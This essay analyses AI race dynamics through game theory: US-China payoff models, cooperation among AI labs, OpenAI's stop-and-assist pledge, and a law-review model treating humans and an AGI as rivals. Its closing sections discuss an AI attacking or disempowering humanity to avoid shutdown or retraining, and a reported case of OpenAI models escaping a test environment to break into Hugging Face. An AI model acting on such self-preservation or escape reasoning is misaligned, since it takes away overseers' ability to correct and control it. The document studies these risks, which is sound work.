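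Interim returns can undermine cooperation even when c is larger than g. Suppose c is 25, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and the countries fix their pace at the outset. If accelerating alone earns a country just over one point more per round than it would earn if both went slowly, it does better to accelerate when its rival goes slowly. One point is small compared with a prize of 100, and current AI products already earn a great deal.

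Two other assumptions make cooperation look easier than it may be. First, a country's odds depend only on the current round's choices, so a cheat's head start disappears once its rival matches its pace. In a real race, the cheat would probably keep some of its lead. Second, the chance of arrival never changes, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation of the model. If that chance rises as the technology improves, both countries may foresee a round in which it will exceed 62.5%. When c is below g, the agreement then unravels backward from that round to the first, as in a game with a known last round.

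### How likely disaster has to be

Papenhausen, a philosophy lecturer, published his argument on the forum LessWrong in August 2026. In his model, both sides get 0 if neither builds superintelligence. If one side wins with an AI it can control, it gets W and the other side gets −W. If the winner loses control of its AI, which happens with probability q, both sides get D, a large negative number. If both build, each has an even chance of winning.

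Building alone is worth (1 − q)W − q|D|. This exceeds 0, the payoff if neither builds, only when q is below W / (W + |D|). The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. Ash's 50% is right only if doom is no worse than winning is good.

Passing the threshold makes a pause possible, but pausing may still require a great deal of trust. The required confidence in this game is (1 − q)W / (q|D|).

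| How bad doom is compared with winning | Threshold | Confidence needed at q = 10% | At q = 20% | At q = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally large | 50% | None is enough | None is enough | 67% |
| 9 times | 10% | 100% | 44% | 7% |
| 99 times | 1% | 9% | 4% | Under 1% |

Papenhausen notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk of doom at 10% or more, and argues that cooperation with China should be possible given such estimates. But if the risk is exactly 10% and doom is nine times as bad, the smallest doubt about whether the other side will cooperate is a reason to build. His case is much stronger if doom is 99 times as bad.

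That ratio depends on values, and people in power may not share his. One reader objected that winning could mean using the resources of the whole reachable universe for one's own values, which might outweigh the loss of everyone now alive. The reader added that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Papenhausen replied that government leaders are not considering life extension. The reader expected them to start at about the time they take extinction seriously.

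Papenhausen also correctly points out that the threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose, since a country deciding whether to break a mutual pause is not about to lose. But fear of losing does raise the required confidence. With a ratio of nine and q at 20%, making defeat three times as bad as victory is good raises it from 44% to 62%. If defeat is mild and q is very low, both sides may prefer racing to pausing, in which case there is no dilemma.

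The two governments may also disagree about the risk. Suppose Washington puts it at 20% and Beijing at 5%, with a ratio of nine for both. Washington would pause if Beijing did, but Beijing would build either way, so both build. Doubt about the other side's beliefs can also prevent a pause. If Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing is below the threshold, it can be at most 70% confident that Beijing will pause. That is enough if Washington puts the risk at 15%, because it then needs 63% confidence, but not if it puts the risk at 12%, because it then needs 81%. Papenhausen mentions that Xi Jinping has spoken of "loss of control" risks, but admits that he does not know what to make of it.

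In principle, a stag hunt treaty needs no enforcement once both sides are sure of each other, but that assurance is hard to get. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military systems are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. Jervis had identified the same problem with weapons whose offensive and defensive forms look alike. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a model of competing firms in which the outcome depends on trust. At low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. Stopping is self-enforcing if each firm can detect the other's racing fast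 enough.

### Why other models give different answers

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives a country a reason to pause that Papenhausen's model lacks, because a country that pauses may still win, and if it does, everyone is safe. In the model, C is the harm from losing control, as a multiple of the value of a safe win. Suppose two countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and small differences in capability matter a lot. The model's formulas then imply that both race if C is below about 1.6 and face a stag hunt if it is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races, because it still has an 18% chance of winning and preventing a disaster. If luck plays a larger part in who wins, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

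A gap in capability can produce a game that is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused, and C is 2. The leader then does better by pausing, whatever its rival does, but the laggard does better by racing, since this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The paper calls this case Subversion.

The paper's "moratorium" has fewer drawbacks than a real one might. When both countries pause, one of them still gets the full benefit of a safe superintelligence, with nothing subtracted for the delay. A ban that lasted decades would have a different payoff. The paper also argues that fear of losing control is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. Most of this evidence is Western, so it is of little use in judging how worried Beijing is.

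Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to a much bleaker conclusion. In the model, either of two players can deploy AGI at any moment. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the player who deployed gets V and the other gets almost nothing. If it is not, both lose D. If V is 40, I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 200, the player who deploys first expects 32 − 40 − 10, or −18, while the player who waits expects −40. Each would therefore rather go first, even at an expected loss, a situation Tan calls the "suicide region". Doubling D changes the payoffs to −58 and −80, but the advantage of going first is still 22 because both players bear the same expected loss from a disaster, whichever of them deploys.

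D cancels because Tan compares deploying with letting the rival deploy. If we add the outcome where neither deploys and both get 0, and give each player an even chance of being first if both deploy, the payoffs are R = 0, T = −18, P = −29 and S = −40. This is a stag hunt in which each player needs to be at least 38% confident that the other will hold back before doing the same. Doubling D lowers that threshold to 16%.

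Tan replies that the countries in Abraham and colleagues' model choose before the race begins, whereas in his model the race is already under way and each country must expect the other to accelerate. The disagreement is about whether either side could still persuade the other to stop, which cannot be determined from the payoffs alone. The answer affects what a "warning shot", a serious accident short of extinction, would do. Tan expects such an accident to change little unless it leads governments to alter the payoffs. In a stag hunt, it could make a pause easier by convincing both sides that D is large.

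Tan also shows how concern about safety can speed up a race. If each player thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe but its rival's only 70%, the expected payoff from waiting while the rival deploys falls from −40 to −60. In the stag hunt version, this raises the confidence each player needs in its rival's cooperation from 38% to 54%.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study of the United States and China, mainly adds the option of sabotage. In its first game, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Root then introduces repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, each of which makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear once Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate. This fits Abraham and colleagues'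 one-shot model, in which accelerating is the dominant strategy if c is zero. The two studies differ on repeated play, which can support restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model.

### Finish lines and players

Most of these models end when someone builds a decisive system. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI has no such endpoint, and that rivals can and will copy whatever the leader builds. America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years. According to Asia Society, the gap between American and Chinese frontier models shrank from 12–14 months to 2–3 months while the United States tightened its chip export controls.

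If advantages do not last, coming second is less bad. Raising B from 20 to 60 in Abraham and colleagues' example halves g to 8. A shared cost of 10 then makes the game a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma, though each side must be 80% confident that the other will cooperate. But a narrow gap also makes sprinting more tempting, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. And how quickly China has caught up so far may be a poor guide to the period Aschenbrenner had in mind, when AI would be rapidly improving itself and a lead of a few months might be decisive.

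James Fearon, a political scientist writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, gives a different reason to think the loser would survive. He argues that AGI will not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or build a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such a strike in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect its systems from networks. If he is right, even a country far ahead in AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, cautions that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expects its rival to gain such a capability might still attack first.

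Treating each country as one player also simplifies the situation. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer their companies. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. In June he saw little sign of an arms control agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* acknowledges that an American governing party also has to win elections every four years, which may favour choices that harm the country in the long run.

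The two countries may have different goals. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may be concentrating on frontier models and China on spreading AI through its economy. Suppose B is 20 for the United States and 60 for China, the shared cost is 10, and the other numbers are unchanged. China is then in a stag hunt and would hold back if the United States did. But the United States is in a prisoner's dilemma and accelerates whatever China does, so China accelerates too.

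## Changing the payoffs between labs, and between humans and AI systems

With those numbers, the United States gains 6 points by accelerating while China holds back. A penalty of more than 6 points for accelerating would turn its prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but the two governments have no higher authority that could impose one. AI companies do answer to governments, courts and customers, so their payoffs should be easier to change.

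### Five ways to make cooperation easier

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, yet they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability law and customers make drug companies pay for most of their failures. AI companies pay for fewer of their failures because buyers cannot easily tell how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

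Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, define cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety. Companies that cooperate in this sense can still compete in every other way. Five factors favour cooperation. One is trust, and each of the other four corresponds to a payoff. The last column of the table below shows the effect of changing each payoff by one point in a stag hunt where a share of the stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3, so that hunters need 75% confidence in each other to hunt the stag.

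| Factor | What changes | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each thinks the other likelier to cooperate | Still 75%, but easier to reach |
| Shared upside | R rises | 60% |
| Low advantage | T falls | 60% |
| Low exposure | S rises | 67% |
| Shared downside | P falls | 67% |

Changing R or T helps more here because the required confidence starts above one half. If it started below one half, small changes to S or P would help more. In a prisoner's dilemma, the first step is to close the gap between T and R. Liability for harm can help by lowering T for a company that cuts corners alone. It also lowers P for companies that all cut corners together.

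Askell and colleagues suggest four strategies: correcting mistaken beliefs about how much rivals' interests conflict, working together on shared research problems where antitrust law allows, opening AI development to oversight, and rewarding high safety standards. One possible reward is early access to the newest computing hardware.

They also compare two schemes in which an industry regulates itself. The American nuclear industry's scheme, which includes inspections, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, possibly because a government regulator backs the nuclear scheme and can punish offenders. Two cases are weak evidence, but the difference is what we would expect from the payoffs, because a pledge without penalties does not change T.

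Askell and colleagues point out that a company may also defect without intending to. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Until then, it could not have accurately told its rivals what it had done.

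### What rivals should know about each other

Openness builds trust, and Askell and colleagues would increase it in small steps so that nobody risks much at once. Yet in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams that know each other's capabilities usually take more risks. These positions are compatible if labs disclose their safety practices, such as whether they test their models and delay unsafe ones, but not their progress. A lab needs to know a rival's practices to trust it, but learning that the rival is close behind makes the lab cut corners.

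In practice the two kinds of information are hard to separate. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability, and that OpenAI was slowing training while it added safeguards. Rivals learned both that OpenAI was showing some restraint and how strong Astra was. OpenAI restarted its largest training run ten days later.

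Outside assessors could help by looking at everything and publishing only what bears on safety. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The rules provide for a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, a way to settle disputes and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

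The pilot gives other labs some information about OpenAI without giving OpenAI any about them. In a stag hunt, each side needs assurance that the other will cooperate, so the pilot will do more for cooperation if rivals submit to similar checks. It also covers safeguards rather than speed, and a lab with good safeguards may still be racing.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

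Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model gives an idea of what this could achieve. When capabilities are public and enmity is 1, a leader that is less than a point ahead sets its safety equal to its lead over the nearest rival. Suppose OpenAI is 0.3 behind the leader and the next team is 0.8 behind. If OpenAI drops out, the leader's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.8. But if the next team is only 0.35 behind, the leader's safety rises only to 0.35, because that team hasn't promised to drop out.

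The Charter does not name anyone to judge whether a rival qualifies. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all saying they work for humanity's benefit. OpenAI's main rivals are therefore value-aligned by their own account, but OpenAI is free to disagree. It can also disagree about how close they are to AGI, and it does not have to act on the promise as long as it expects to build AGI first.

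Enforcement became a little more plausible in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation overseen by a nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on conditions. One condition, according to Not For Private Gain, requires the new company to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. Another requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, in decisions about safety and security.

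OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions that covers. If helping a competitor counts as an ordinary business decision, the directors may weigh what it would cost investors. The nonprofit's board is also not very independent, since nine of its eleven members sit on the company's board too, as *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, notes. The nonprofit has used its powers, though. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed.

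OpenAI's *Our principles*, published in April 2026, sets out new principles for the company. Under one of them, adaptability, OpenAI expects to revise its positions and commits to being open about when and why. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found that the emphasis had shifted from AGI and long-term risk to the effects AI is already having. In a policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) said the new principles guide its work.

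In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI whether it still stands by its promise to stop and assist, and what it has done to prepare. It wanted the answer in OpenAI's first annual mission report, which the restructuring agreements require and which was due soon. Rivals can't rely on the promise if even the people who monitor OpenAI don't know whether it still holds.

### Humans and AI systems as the two players

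*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, *Virginia Law Review*, 2026; draft circulated in 2024) applies the same reasoning to a conflict between humanity and an AGI. The AGI has different goals from those its makers wanted, and it could win a fight with humanity but isn't certain to.

Under current law, an AI system is property. If it spends effort on its own goals, its owner gains by shutting it down or retraining it. Either would prevent the system from achieving those goals, so it has reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein give each side two moves: attack, which means trying to permanently disempower the other side, and ignore, which means leaving it alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting down or retraining the AI. The payoffs below list humanity's first.

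| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

These are Axelrod's payoffs multiplied by a thousand, so attacking is the dominant strategy for both sides. They are based on the assumptions that a successful attacker takes what the loser would have used, that attacking is better than being attacked, and that mutual attack destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the conflict might instead be a stag hunt from the start. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

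Salib and Goldstein look for ways to make peace more attractive to the AI, because threatening it with punishment does not help. The AI already expects humans to shut it down, so a fine or a criminal sentence adds nothing to what it stands to lose.

### Why a right not to be deleted falls short

If the law forbids people to delete an AI system or change its goals without its consent, but still lets them put it to work for human purposes, humans can exploit the system or ignore it, and the system can obey or attack. Salib and Goldstein suppose that this protection moves 1,500 points from humans to the AI when humans exploit it and it obeys. Humans then get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring the AI, and the AI gets 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get by attacking. Exploitation and obedience are now in equilibrium.

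That peace is fragile. The AI obeys only if the right is worth more than 1,000 to it, and humans keep exploiting the AI, rather than ignoring it, only if they are left with more than 3,000. Both conditions can hold only if the original payoff for attacking alone is above 4,000. When Salib and Goldstein lower that payoff from 5,000 to 3,999, no transfer works. They present this as a small change in assumptions, but it cuts the payoff by about a fifth.

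The peace also depends on humans continuing to exploit the AI. If they left it alone instead, it could get 5,000 points by attacking. Because every point the AI gains is a point humans lose, the AI has reason to expect that humans will one day take the right away.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. Courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine, but a contract not to attack would be worthless because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it.

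Without enforcement, each bargain is a small prisoner's dilemma, in which the buyer does best by taking the goods and not paying. If the cheated party can sue, cheating yields 2 and keeping the bargain yields 3. That is far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack, but an attack ends the game, while the two sides can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, so peace yields more than attacking.

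There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is worth taking seriously, but none of the people involved had a partner that might soon become far more capable than they were.

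### How much trade it takes

Peace being the best payoff does not make it the only equilibrium. If the other side is going to attack, attacking still pays 1,000 and trading pays nothing. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that contract rights leave the players in a stag hunt. If peace is worth V to each side, the required confidence is

1,000 / (V − 4,000).

| Trades each side expects | Value of peace, V | Required confidence |
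|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

When trade has only just become worth more than attack, then, almost any doubt about the other side is a reason to attack. Salib and Goldstein reply that peace would also be the risk-dominant outcome, because the gains from peace would be far larger than the gains from war. But peace is risk-dominant only if V is above 6,000. In a smaller example in their appendix, peace pays 12, attacking alone 10, mutual attack 2 and being attacked 0. They call peace risk-dominant there too, but neither outcome is, because peace and attack have the same expected payoff when the other side is equally likely to choose either.

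They also leave out discounting, which makes a gain worth less the later or less certain it is. They say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more rounds of trade, but that holds only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth a fraction w of the one before, endless trade is worth 3 / (1 − w), which is above 5,000 only if w is above 0.9994. At w = 0.999, the total never exceeds 3,000, however long the trading lasts.

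This condition is harder to meet when the two sides trade less often. With one trade a day, a player must value next year's gains at at least about 80% of this year's, and with one trade a month, at over 99%. An AI that thought it had a one-in-four chance of being replaced each year would fall short even with daily trades.

The model also favors peace by fixing an attacker's total at 5,000 whenever it attacks, as if it had to give back everything it had earned from trade. A real attacker would probably keep much of that. It would compare the gains from attacking with the trade still to come, so peace would be safe only while at least 1,667 trades remained. Salib and Goldstein do say that their result requires a game with no fixed last round.

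### Law, human labour and growing AI power

Salib and Goldstein think that law can supply the assurance that players in a stag hunt need. Police, judges and companies mostly follow the law, so an AI could use a statute granting it rights to predict how millions of people were likely to treat it. They favour granting the rights early, while humans could still dominate the systems, because giving up that advantage would be a sacrifice and therefore a believable sign of good faith.

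But they also argue that granting AI systems rights early is not very risky, because humans would unite to withdraw the rights if AI systems did something frightening. That makes the rights less reassuring to an AI, which could lose them because of something a different AI had done.

The trade has to last, and Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage to explain how it could, even if AI becomes better than humans at everything. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she does better to pay an accountant $300. Likewise, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for something more valuable. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy, which people also need to live, would do better to seize the power supply.

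Comparative advantage shows that a very capable AI could gain something from trading with people. For the AI to prefer peace, trade has to be worth more to it than everything it could take by force, which is a much stronger condition.

How much an AI system could take from humans depends on its strength. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. Each side expects to get 40% of the resources by fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40%. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90%, it expects 72% from fighting and will accept nothing less in peace. An AI that could win without losing anything and needed nothing from people would have no reason to trade with them, and giving it rights would make no difference.

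Rights could help bring that about, since an AI that can own property can buy computing power and weapons. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to these rights. AI systems would be barred from improving themselves without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence, and they would have to report how they used their computing power. They would have no right to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private. An AI with property and contracts has something to lose, so penalties could deter it.

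Humans could also lower the AI's payoff from an attack. A shutdown system that worked only some of the time would make attacking riskier, and so would a mechanism that crippled the production of advanced chips if humans were about to lose. But a shutdown system is as useful for attack as for defence, so building one could threaten the AI and recreate Jervis's security dilemma.
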